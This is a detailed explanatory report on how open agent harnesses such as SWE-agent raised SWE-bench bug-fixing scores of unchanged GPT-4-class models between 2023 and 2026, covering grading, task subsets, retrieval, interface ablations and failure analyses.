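# How open harnesses raised the bug-fixing scores of unchanged GPT-4-class models, 2023 to 2026

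## Background: the benchmark, the models and the harness

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, measures how often an AI system can fix real software problems. Its tasks come from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code and users report bugs as "issues". The system receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It must return a patch, a file listing which lines to change. The benchmark then runs hidden tests to check whether the patch works. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which it does.

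Resolve rates for OpenAI's GPT-4 models rose several-fold within about a year. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported GPT-4 scores from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of tasks, depending on the software around the model. That software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model context and tools, feeds results back to it and runs the loop. This report covers how much scores rose while the model stayed the same, which changes to the harness produced the rise, and when it stopped.

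### From issue to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built each task in *SWE-bench* from an accepted pull request, which is a developer's proposed set of changes to a project. The pull request had to contain both a fix and changes to the project's tests. They used the fix as the reference solution and the tests in the grader, the program that scores patches. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of 2023 could take in at once. The reference fix changes 33 lines on average, with a median closer to 15.

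Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the reference fix, then sorted them into two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the fix and passed after it, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times and check that nothing else broke. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes.

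A short issue from astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows the grading at work. Astropy reads tables in a format called QDP, where a line such as `READ SERR 1 2` marks the columns that have error values. A user reported that astropy crashed if the line was in lower case, although QDP itself ignores case. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to Claude 2, a 2023 model from the company Anthropic, along with the file that needed editing. Claude 2 found the upper-case search pattern and replaced it with a lower-case one. The grader then works through these steps:

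1. It restores astropy to the version just before the developers' fix and installs it in a prepared environment.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the file, the grader tries to repair its line counts and surrounding context, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and records a pass or a fail for each one on the two lists. A listed test that is missing from the output counts as a fail.

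Claude 2's patch failed at the last step. The single FAIL_TO_PASS test still failed, and so did several of the eight PASS_TO_PASS tests, because the new pattern no longer matched the upper-case commands that astropy had read correctly before. The developers had fixed the bug by making the pattern ignore case.

The grader runs tests on a patch and never compares it with the developers' own. In another task, a regression model in the library scikit-learn crashed on true/false inputs. Claude 2 wrote a helper function to convert them to numbers, while the developers had used an option of an existing call. Claude 2's patch was clumsier, but it received full credit because it passed the one FAIL_TO_PASS test and all nine PASS_TO_PASS tests.

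### Three sets of tasks

The original set, now usually called Full, has 2,294 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 accepted ones that resolved an issue and touched test files. They then ran the tests for each and dropped any candidate if the project would not install, if no test went from fail to pass, or if the tests relied on a function or class name that only the fix introduced, because nobody could guess such a name from the issue. Of the remaining tasks, 850, or 37%, come from the web framework Django.

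Running 2,294 tasks is expensive, and in March 2024 the benchmark's team released Lite, a subset of 300. According to the SWE-bench website, the team removed tasks whose issue had fewer than 40 words, contained images or outside links, or pointed to other issues, pull requests or particular commits. They also removed tasks whose reference fix edited more than one file, made more than three separate edits, or created or deleted a file, as well as tasks whose tests checked the wording of error messages. Then they sampled 300 of the remaining tasks. The website describes Lite as preserving the original's difficulty range, while OpenAI describes it as an easier sample. OpenAI's description seems right, because Lite excludes every fix that edits more than one file.

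OpenAI released another subset, Verified, in August 2024 because it was concerned that some tasks were impossible. In one scikit-learn task, for instance, a patch passes only if it raises a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on, but the issue doesn't mention a warning. OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from Full. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings on each question and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either, along with tasks that had other major problems.

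This was a strict filter. It flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and altogether it removed 68.3%. OpenAI conceded that it had probably thrown out some good tasks. From the 540 or so that were left it kept as many as possible of those needing more than an hour's work, then filled the set up to 500 at random. A typical survivor is a bug in the algebra library SymPy, where the issue shows one expression that crashes and the test checks that same expression. (Later checks found faults that the screening had missed.)

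Scores on different task sets therefore cannot be compared directly. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran the same harness with GPT-4 Turbo on two sets and resolved 12.47% of Full and 18.00% of Lite. OpenAI ran GPT-4o in the Agentless harness and got 33.2% on Verified, about twice the 16% it got on Full with the same model and harness.

There is also no fixed ratio for converting scores between versions of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent scored 1.4 times as high on Lite as on Full, while a much simpler method with the same model scored twice as high. The reasons for the shifts differ too. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them and compared scores within each group. Scores within a group hardly changed from Full to Lite, as expected if Lite merely has a larger share of easy tasks. They rose from Full to Verified, which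 is consistent with the removal of tasks that no one could have solved.

### Frozen models and their names

A model is frozen if its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change between two measurements. Yang and colleagues used a frozen model and redesigned only what surrounded it. In practice, freezing a commercial model means calling a dated snapshot. OpenAI also offers undated names, which are aliases for snapshots. For example, `gpt-4-turbo-preview` pointed to a snapshot from January 2024, and `gpt-4-turbo` pointed to one from April.

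Three model snapshots recur in the published results. Yang and colleagues used `gpt-4-1106-preview`, the first GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, for SWE-agent. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used its successor, `gpt-4-0125-preview`, for AutoCodeRover, a harness they presented that April. OpenAI used `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, the original GPT-4o, for its tests on Verified.

The label "GPT-4" on a leaderboard may mean any of several models. Jimenez and colleagues used it for `gpt-4-32k-0613`, which is older than all three of these. Zhang and colleagues used it for the January 2024 snapshot. OpenAI gave a range of 2.7% to 28.3% without saying which snapshot produced either score. Martinez and Franch (2025) studied 178 leaderboard entries for *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* and had to piece together the models from entry names, data files, papers and blog posts, because the rules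 did not require submitters to document their systems. Some entries name the snapshot, such as "SWE-agent + GPT-4 (1106)". When an entry does not, the difference between its score and that of another "GPT-4" entry may reflect a change of model as well as a change of harness.

Rerunning the old experiments would settle some of these doubts, but this is mostly no longer possible. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, both GPT-4 Turbo previews shut down on 26 March 2026. The list also gave a second shutdown date, in October, for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, but a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that the model was already unavailable. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and by November it was no longer listed among OpenAI's upcoming retirements. Two later GPT-4o snapshots remain available until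 14 January 2027, but they are different models.

### What a harness does

The word "harness" has two uses in this field. Anthropic distinguishes an agent harness, the system that lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs and scores the tests. Only the agent harness helps to produce the patch, and "harness" on its own means that one from here on. The scoring program is the grader. A harness can take on up to seven jobs:

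- Find the code that needs changing. AutoCodeRover offers the model commands that look up a class or a function by name.
- Show the code to the model. SWE-agent displays at most 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers.
- Turn the model's output into an edit. In SWE-agent the model gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text.
- Run the code and return the output, so that the model can see whether the bug still occurs.
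- Manage the context, meaning the text that the model receives at each step. SWE-agent cuts all but the last five outputs down to a single line each.
- Choose among candidate patches. The harness in *Agentless* (2024) samples several patches and ranks them with two kinds of test: reproduction tests, which the model writes from the issue to make the bug appear, and regression tests, which are existing tests that should still pass.
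- Stop. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task, and a run that went over the limit submitted whatever edits it had made so far.

Few harnesses do all seven. The simplest is the retrieval baseline, which picks files by text search, shows them to the model in a single call and takes the reply as the patch. Martinez and Franch sorted leaderboard systems by a pipeline similar to these seven, with phases that include reproducing the issue, locating the fault, generating a patch and ranking the candidates. Their scheme has no separate phase for managing context or for stopping, though harnesses for the same model differ in both.

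The reverse experiment holds the harness fixed and changes the model. The "bash only" view of the SWE-bench leaderboard does this by running every model in the same minimal harness. The main Verified leaderboard mixes harnesses and models, so a gap between two of its entries could come from the harness, the model or both.

### Counting successes

Most published scores are pass@1: the system submits one patch per task, and the score is the share of patches that pass. The related measure pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that pass. Then

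pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With ten attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. A real user has no such oracle. On 164 short programming problems, their model Codex-S solved 37.7% with a single attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the hidden tests were used to pick the best one. When they instead submitted the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A harness that generates many patches and submits one, chosen without seeing the hidden tests, still earns a pass@1 score, though it uses more computation to get there. If the patch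 is chosen using the grader's tests, the result is pass@k.

Even pass@1 is somewhat noisy. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite, the average score changed little from run to run, but the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably.

Gains can be stated in percentage points, the difference between two rates, or as a multiple, one rate divided by the other. Both compare results for the same model on the same tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo on Full, Yang and colleagues report 1.31% for the retrieval baseline and 12.47% for SWE-agent, a gain of 11.2 points and a multiple of 9.5. On Lite, the rates are 2.67% and 18.00%, a larger gain in points (15.3) but a smaller multiple (6.7). Multiples are also sensitive to small changes when the starting score is low. The baseline solved 8 of the 300 Lite tasks, and if it had solved 10, the multiple would have been 5.4.

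## October 2023 to early 2024: one model call with retrieved files

Jimenez and colleagues built the retrieval baseline that produced the first SWE-bench scores. The model got only one call, so it could not open another file, run the code or revise its answer.

### Ranking the files

The search used the issue text as its query and ranked the project's files with BM25, a word-matching formula that is much older than language models. A file ranks high if it often contains words from the query, above all words that few other files contain. For one query word, let f be the number of times it occurs in the file and n the number of files that contain it. N is the number of files in the project, L the length of this file and A the average length. In a common version of BM25, the word adds this much to the file's score:

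ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The rest of the formula grows with f but levels off below k + 1, so the hundredth occurrence of a word adds almost nothing. This part also lowers the scores of long files, which contain more of every word. The constants k and b, typically 1.2 and 0.75, set the strength of these two effects.

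Suppose an invented project has 1,000 files, averaging 1,000 words each, and a bug like the astropy one, where a table in QDP format fails to load. For simplicity, the query has two words, "qdp" and "table". Three files contain "qdp", so that word has a weight of 5.66, while 400 files contain "table", which has a weight of 0.92.

| File | Length in words | Count of "qdp" | Count of "table" | Score | Score if the query is only "table" |
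|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `qdp.py` | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 12.7 | 1.6 |
| `ui.py` | 3,000 | 1 | 30 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| `table.py` | 5,000 | 0 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The file with the bug, `qdp.py`, ranks first by a wide margin because the user named the format. If the user had written only that a table would not load, the order would be reversed, with `qdp.py` last. BM25 therefore works well when an issue names the broken part of the program but badly when it describes only the symptom.

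Jimenez and colleagues made one small improvement by putting each file's path at the top of its text, so that a file name in the issue would count as a match. They decided against dense retrieval, which uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. They rejected it because issues and files are both very long, and because the query is in ordinary language while the files are code. In 2025, *SweRank*, a system for finding the code behind an issue, was still motivated by the observation that conventional code-ranking models struggle with long descriptions of failures.

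### One prompt, one patch

Jimenez and colleagues put as many of the top-ranked files into the prompt as would fit within a set limit. They tried limits of 13,000, 27,000 and 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The prompt contained, in order, a sentence of instructions, the issue, the project's README file, the retrieved files, an example of a patch, and a request for a single patch in the same format.

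Not all of this text was useful. One prompt in *SWE bench bm25 27K*, a published set of prebuilt prompts, concerns a bug in Qiskit, a quantum-computing library outside the 12 test projects. The issue includes the project's warning to users who ignore its bug-report template, and the "code" after it begins with a README and its licence badge.

The model then wrote one patch, choosing the most probable next token at each step. A patch must name the file, give the line numbers of each change and reproduce the old lines along with the new ones. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably contained few patch files compared with ordinary code. They also asked models to rewrite whole files, but this worked worse. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks by writing patches and 2.2% by rewriting files.

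One task from matplotlib, a plotting library, suited this method. A user complained that the options `sharex` and `sharey` accepted `True` and `False` but not 1 and 0. The error message in the issue included the filename `gridspec.py`, and Claude 2 solved the task by adding 1 and 0 to a pair of conditions.

### Results with searched files and with the right files

With BM25, Claude 2 had the best score in the original experiments, solving 45 tasks (1.96% of Full) with the smallest of the three limits. In the table below, the "right files" are those that the developers edited in their own fix.

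| Limit in tokens | Tasks with all the right files in the prompt | Tasks with none of them | Claude 2's resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 26.1% | 65.2% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 39.8% | 48.7% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 45.9% | 41.6% | 1.22% |

Larger prompts contained the right files more often, yet the score fell. The first drop was only about two tasks, but at 50,000 tokens Claude 2 solved 28 tasks instead of 45. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that irrelevant code made it harder for the models to find the lines to change. Claude 2's results also got worse as total input length grew.

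To separate the search from the patch-writing, Jimenez and colleagues ran a second version with "oracle" retrieval, which gives the model the files changed by the real fix. A developer starting on a bug would not know which files these are. They may also be insufficient, since a fix can depend on code in files it does not change. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%, or 110 tasks. Poor search had therefore more than halved its score, but it still failed on 95% of the tasks when given the right files.

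GPT-4's oracle score was 1.74%. To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran `gpt-4-32k-0613` on only a random quarter of the benchmark, and it solved ten of the 574 tasks. (Their text also gives the score as 1.3%, but ten out of 574 is 1.74%.) They obtained patches for 472 of the tasks, probably because the right files fit into the model's context window for only about 84% of tasks. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3%.

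The same small sample can explain why GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the tasks from before 2023 but none of the 61 from 2023, a gap that might otherwise suggest memorization. Most of the other models did about equally well on both groups. A model with a 1.96% success rate would fail all 61 tasks about 30% of the time by chance.

Jimenez and colleagues then made the job easier by cutting the right files down to the lines that the developers had edited, plus 15 lines on either side. Claude 2 improved from 4.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4 reached 3.4%, but it produced 2,228 patches in this experiment and 472 in the earlier one. Its two scores therefore cover different samples of tasks, so Claude 2's modest gain is better evidence of how much the trimming helped. A single attempt still usually failed, even when the prompt showed almost exactly where to work.

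Some failures came from misreading the surrounding code. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, an option called `napoleon_use_param` was supposed to control how the program formatted one section. Jimenez and colleagues gave the right files to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained to write patches. It edited the correct function but made it behave as if the option were always on, so the patch failed a test with the option off.

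### Where GPT-4 Turbo's patches failed

The most detailed comparison with later harnesses is for GPT-4 Turbo. Its baseline solved about 30 tasks on Full (1.31%) and 8 on Lite (2.67%). Yang and colleagues put the average cost at $0.13 a task, roughly the price of 13,000 input tokens for that model at the time.

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's patches never reached the tests because they could not be applied to the project. Jimenez and colleagues report that 26.9% applied on Full and 29.7% (89 of 300) on Lite. In the oracle experiment with the older GPT-4, the grader had to repair 103 of the 150 patches it managed to apply.

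The location of the edits was the other large problem. The comparison in *Agentless* checks whether each patch on Lite edited every place that the developers' fix had edited, with extra edits allowed:

| What the GPT-4 patch achieved on Lite | Share of tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Covered the right file | 47.3% | 142 |
| Covered the right function | 23.3% | 70 |
| Covered the right lines | 12.7% | 38 |
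| Resolved the issue | 2.67% | 8 |

This measure is approximate because a bug can sometimes be fixed in a different place. Still, more than half of the patches missed the right file, and half of those that covered it missed the right function. The counts also overlap with the formatting problem. If they come from the same run as the 89 applied patches, which is likely since both have 8 solved tasks, at least 53 patches covered the right file but could not be applied.

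A better patch format might have raised the baseline from 8 solved tasks to about 27 out of 300. Only 89 patches applied, and 8 of those, or 9%, solved their task. The estimate of 27 assumes that all 300 would have done equally well if they had applied. That is probably too generous, since Jimenez and colleagues found that models made more formatting errors in longer patches. The larger version of SWE-Llama produced patches that applied in 53.6% of tasks on Full, twice GPT-4 Turbo's share, but resolved only 0.70%. However, it had also learned in training to edit every file in the prompt, which is the wrong approach when a search has supplied most of them by mistake.

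Valid patches failed mostly because they did not address the cause of the bug. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 76 of the older GPT-4's patches from the oracle experiment by their test results. Ten resolved the issue. With another 30, the tests for the bug still failed and the other tests still passed. A further 29 left the bug in place and broke something else. The remaining seven fixed all or part of the problem but did not pass every required test. GPT-4's applied patches were also shorter than the developers' fixes for the same tasks, averaging 21 lines in total against 34.

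### What the baseline measured

Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the leading models "can resolve only the simplest issues". Their experiments support that conclusion only for models that get one attempt, see only the files chosen by a word search, and must write a correctly formatted patch without running anything. They also acknowledged that they had tested only the simplest approaches, and encouraged others to try agents and tools. SWE-bench's website now describes the 1.96% as the score of an "initial" baseline.

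Other researchers soon compared their own harnesses with the published one-call scores. *MAGIS* (2024), for example, is a harness that divides the work among several model-driven agents, and it ran GPT-4 on the same quarter of the benchmark. Comparing two harnesses this way is reasonable as long as the GPT-4 snapshots match. It shows little about the best score GPT-4 could reach, because the one-call score is only a lower limit.

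The baseline also ranks models unreliably. On Full, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% in a single call, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's 1.31%. When Yang and colleagues ran both models in SWE-agent, the order reversed, with GPT-4 Turbo at 12.47% and Claude 3 Opus at 10.46%. GPT-4 Turbo's low baseline score had much to do with the form of the task, probably in large part because so few of its patches could be applied.

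A developer would have noticed some of the errors within minutes. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 76 GPT-4 patches and found that 33 broke at least one test that had passed before, as Claude 2's astropy patch did. They suggested letting models run the existing tests before deciding whether to keep editing or submit.

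## March to May 2024: SWE-agent and an interface built for models

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a commercial agent that could open files, run code and revise its own work. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives Devin's score as 13.86%, or 79 of 570 tasks drawn at random from Full. Cognition compared this with the 1.96% that Claude 2 had scored in a single call with files found by search. Devin received the issue text and a copy of the project, and had up to 45 minutes per task. Of its successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes. In one, on a scikit-learn task, Devin copied a line from the issue that used a variable too early. It then ran a test, read the error and corrected the line, which a model limited to a single call cannot do.

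This score is weak evidence about harnesses because Cognition kept the code private and did not name the models inside, so nobody could run the same models in another harness and compare. The sample of 570 tasks also gives it a margin of error of about three points either way.

Open projects soon followed. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that began as OpenDevin and was initially inspired by Devin. SWE-agent came out at about the same time but was not a response to Devin. Gergely (2024), in *How do AI software engineering agents work?*, reports that seven people at Princeton started it in October 2023, just after releasing SWE-bench, with only two of them working on it full time. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition* compared its launch score of 12.29% on Full with Devin's 13.86%. Yang and colleagues later reported 12.47%, or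 four more tasks solved. Their code was public and their main model was a known snapshot, so others can trace where the score came from.

### Thought, command, output

SWE-agent puts the model in a loop with a Linux machine that has the project installed. Each step goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the issue and the history of the run so far.
2. The model writes a short thought and exactly one command.
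3. The harness runs the command and returns the output, followed by the name of the open file and the current directory.

The loop ends when the model enters the command `submit` or the run reaches its $4 cap. The harness then generates the patch by comparing the edited project with the original. Because the model doesn't write the patch file, it can't produce a patch that fails to apply to the code, which was the most common failure of GPT-4 Turbo's retrieval baseline.

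Before its first step, the model receives documentation for its commands and an example of a successful run on a practice task, followed by the issue and a list of tips. Yang and colleagues wrote the tips by hand after reading failed runs. One tip is to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and another is that a command that failed once will fail again unless the model changes it.

If the model's reply is not in the right format, the harness prompts it for another. Once the harness gets a valid reply, it deletes the bad attempts from the history to leave mostly correct examples of the model's own work. Three bad replies in a row end the run, but this happened only twice in all the main experiments.

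### The parts of the interface

Yang and colleagues use the term agent-computer interface (ACI) for the commands and the form in which the model sees their results. They took the idea from research on how people use computers. Programmers work faster in a good code editor than in a bare terminal, and the team suspected that models would also benefit from tools that suited them. They kept the ordinary Linux shell and added a few new commands.

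Three of these are for searching. `find_file` looks for a file by name. `search_dir` lists the files in a directory that contain a given text, with the number of matches in each. `search_file` lists the matching lines in one file. If a search has more than 50 results, the harness shows none of them, only a message to narrow the query. In one SymPy task, the model's search for "Derivative" showed only that more than 182 files matched.

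The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's total length and the number of lines above and below the window. The model can scroll or jump to a line. Linux commands can also print part of a file, but they do not save the position, so the model would have to calculate new line numbers each time it read further.

To edit the open file, the model gives the numbers of the lines to replace, which it can copy from the screen instead of counting lines. The viewer then automatically displays the updated file.

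A linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it, checks every edit to a Python file. Yang and colleagues set it to report only serious faults such as syntax errors, wrong indentation and undefined names. If an edit introduces one, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the code with the edit, and the code before it. The team tried leaving out parts of this message and found, for instance, that the model repeated the same faulty command more often when it wasn't shown the edited code.

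A drawback of the linter is that it forces the model to make some edits in a certain order. To remove a parameter from a function, the model must first remove every use of it, or do everything in a single edit. Deleting the parameter alone would leave undefined names, and the harness would reject the change.

The last part of the interface manages the history. SWE-agent replaces each output older than the last five with a line such as `Old output omitted (101 lines)`, but keeps the model's thoughts and commands. This saves tokens and removes outdated copies of files that the model has since edited. SWE-agent also tells the model when a command has succeeded without output. Many Linux commands print nothing when they succeed, and models tended to run more commands to find out what had happened.

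Yang and colleagues chose these details on a separate development set by reading runs and by trying combinations of settings on 37 of its tasks. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 15.1% there with the 100-line viewer and 10.8% with a 200-line viewer.

### One edit

A task from requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, shows the editor in use. A user reported that the library failed if a program supplied the word GET as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. The function `builtin_str` turned the bytes into text that still contained the `b` and the quotation marks, so the server returned a "page not found" error.

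The issue named the file `sessions.py`. GPT-4 Turbo searched for it, opened it, searched inside it for `builtin_str` and jumped to line 428, where the conversion took place. It then replaced that one line. Without a comment that the model also added, the command was:

```
edit 428:428
        if isinstance(method, bytes):
            method = method.decode('ascii')
        method = builtin_str(method)
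end_of_edit
```

The linter found no fault, so the harness applied the edit and displayed the 100 lines around it. In shortened form, the model saw this:

```
[File: /psf__requests/requests/sessions.py (674 lines total)]
(377 more lines above)
...
429:        if isinstance(method, bytes):
430:            method = method.decode('ascii')
431:        method = builtin_str(method)
...
(197 more lines below)
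```

Next the model wrote a short script that sent a request with `b'GET'`, ran it and got a success code. It then deleted the script and submitted its patch, having used ten commands in all. The patch passed the hidden tests, but the model had not followed the tip about reproducing the bug first, so it never checked that its script would have failed on the old code. It also wrote its own conversion, whereas the developers fixed the bug by calling a helper function already in the library.

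### From one call to SWE-agent

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite in four setups. In the two "plain shell" setups, the model worked in a loop but had only standard Linux commands.

| Setup | Tasks solved, of 300 | Resolve rate | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 8 | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 22 | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell with a demonstration | 33 | 11.00% | $1.46 |
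| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.00% | $1.67 |

SWE-agent solved 46 more tasks than the baseline, and 25 of those 46 were already within reach of a plain shell with a demonstration. The special interface accounts for the other 21. The loop and the example therefore contributed slightly more than the interface did, at least when added in this order. (With newer models the plain shell went much further: SWE-bench reports 65% on Verified for mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python from July 2025.)

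Much of the first gain, from 8 tasks to 22, may come from the patch format, since the baseline might have reached about 27 if all its patches had applied to the code. The harness produces the patch in both the plain shell and SWE-agent. These results cannot separate the benefit of that from the benefit of exploring the project and running code.

Yang and colleagues give two figures for the interface's advantage. The 10.7-point gain in their introduction compares SWE-agent, given a demonstration, to a plain shell without one. The 64% relative increase compares the two setups when both had a demonstration, where the gap is 7.0 points. Without a demonstration, SWE-agent solved 16.3% of tasks, 9.0 points more than the plain shell. Adding the demonstration helped the plain shell solve 11 more tasks and SWE-agent only five more, as one would expect if simple commands need less explaining.

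SWE-agent solved 286 tasks on Full, which is too close to Devin's result on a sample to say which was better. On Lite, it solved 54 of the 300 tasks, including 30 of the 114 from Django but only eight of the 77 from SymPy. There was no sign that older issues, which the model was more likely to have seen in training, were easier. SWE-agent solved 18 of the 105 tasks from before 2020 and seven of the 30 from 2023.

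The costs in the table leave out failed runs, which were more expensive. Solved tasks on Full cost $1.59 on average and unsolved ones $2.52, so the whole run must have cost at least about $5,500, or about $19 per solved issue. The same calculation gives about $10 for the retrieval baseline, but SWE-agent solved nearly ten times as many issues.

### Taking the interface apart

To see which parts mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite after each change. The full version solved 54 tasks, or 18.0%.

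| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No edit command | 10.3% | 23 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 18 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 16 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 11 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 9 |
| Full history of outputs | 15.0% | 9 |
| No added search commands | 15.7% | 7 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 5 |

The smallest of these losses could be chance. The six repeat runs of the standard version solved between 52 and 56 tasks, but not the same ones. The pass@2 rate of 23.89% implies that, for an average pair of runs, about 36 tasks were solved by only one of them. Differences that large would normally make a run's total vary by about four tasks. A gap of five or seven between two single runs is therefore weak evidence, but a gap of 16 or more is hard to explain by chance.

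The edit command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent solved 31 tasks, about the same as the plain shell's 33, even with the viewer and search commands. The model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a Linux tool that is convenient for changing one line but awkward for several. Neither method displays the result, so the model could miss a botched edit. Restoring the edit command raised the total to 45 tasks, and adding the linter raised it to 54.

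The viewer results fit what Jimenez and colleagues had found with retrieved files, where Claude 2 did worse as the prompt grew. Showing the whole file gives the model every line it could need but makes the relevant ones harder to find. A 30-line window is too short to show a long function in full. Keeping every old output in full also lowered the score, as it had on the development set, though there by only one point.

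One kind of search tool was worse than having none. Yang and colleagues had modelled it on the search function in ordinary editors. It displayed one match at a time with the surrounding lines, and the model could move to the next or previous match. People who use such a tool look at a few results and then stop or try another word, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match. Each one added text to the history and increased the cost, and some runs used up their budget or context window this way.

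With no added search tool, the model used the Linux commands `grep` and `find`, which print all their results in one step, though the output can be too long. SWE-agent's summarized search also takes one step but limits its output. The model solved only seven more tasks with it than with the plain Linux commands, so there is stronger evidence that a bad search tool does harm than that a good one helps.

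### How runs succeeded and failed

Of the 286 successful runs on Full, 156 started with a test, in which the model created a file, wrote a script in it and ran it. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user complained that it ignored reminder tags made only of punctuation. The model wrote a file with two tagged comments and ran pylint, which reported only one of them. After the model changed the search pattern, pylint reported both. From the fifth step on, the typical run alternated between editing and running code.

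Editing remained difficult even with the new command. The linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of the 2,294 runs on Full, or 51.7%, which Gergely mistakenly gives as the share of edits. Rejections were less common in successful runs, occurring in 113 of 286, or 39.5%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the model recovered from rejected edits. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of ending in a valid edit. After one rejection the chance was 57.2%, and it kept falling with each further rejection. They suggest that models struggle to recover from their own errors, and some runs did get stuck, with up to 33 rejected edits. But part of the drop must occur because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time and more likely to fail again, even if the first failure does no harm.

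Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each failed run on Lite with the developers' fix and assign it to one of nine categories. By these labels, in 52.0% of the 248 failures the agent either changed a sensible part of the code incorrectly or fixed the reported case but not the general problem. In another 23.4%, it never recovered from a series of rejected edits. These shares are approximate, because the team checked the labels against only 15 runs they had sorted by hand, with 87% agreement.

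Even so, SWE-agent picked the right files to edit more often than the retrieval baseline, where more than half of the patches missed the right file. Yang and colleagues also scored how well the edited files matched those in the developers' fixes, on a measure that penalizes both missed files and unnecessary ones. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo reached 59%, against 45% for word search with Claude 3 Opus. The models differ, so the harness may not account for the whole gap.

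One of the wrong fixes concerned Django's administration pages, where a label referred to an input field that did not exist because the page showed only text at that point. GPT-4 Turbo found the right file but added a method to the wrong class. It then submitted the fix without running anything, on the assumption that it could not start a Django server. The correct fix overrode a small property of the widget, as other parts of Django already did.

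Running a test would have exposed that mistake, but a test only helps if it covers the right behavior. When Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, it solved 23% of a sample of 100 tasks, compared with its usual 13.86%. It still failed the other 77, even though it could check its work against the tests that would grade it.

### Whether a larger budget would have helped

Yang and colleagues suspected that raising the $4 cap would add little, because successful runs finished early. The median successful run took 12 steps and cost $1.21. They compare this with the mean for unsuccessful runs, which was 21 steps and $2.52. The mean for successful runs was 14.7 steps and $1.59, so the gap is smaller than their comparison suggests.

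The paper's other evidence is how the runs ended. On Full, the model submitted a patch on its own 1,589 times, and 266 of those patches, or 17%, were correct. Another 678 runs hit the cap, and only 20 of them, or 3%, had a correct fix by then. If a larger budget had let all 678 finish with the same 17% success rate, SWE-agent would have solved about 93 more tasks and scored 16.5%. This estimate is optimistic, since the runs that hit the cap were probably on harder tasks.

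Some of them had also stopped making progress. In the SymPy task, the model eventually found the `Derivative` class and entered `scroll_down` 21 times, looking for a property called `kind`. It ran out of budget with 194 lines left in a file of 3,389. A larger budget would have let it finish the file, but the class inherited `kind` rather than defining it, and the fix was to add a new definition.

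Spending the money on fresh attempts had much more potential than raising the cap on a single run. One run of SWE-agent solved 17.94% of Lite on average, while six runs together solved 32.67%, or 98 tasks. However, SWE-agent had no way to pick the correct patch from several.

### The same interface with Claude 3 Opus

Yang and colleagues designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, so it might have suited only that model. They tested this by running Claude 3 Opus in it with the same commands and settings. Opus scored 10.46% on Full, 2.8 times its 3.79% with retrieval, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 9.5 times its own retrieval result.

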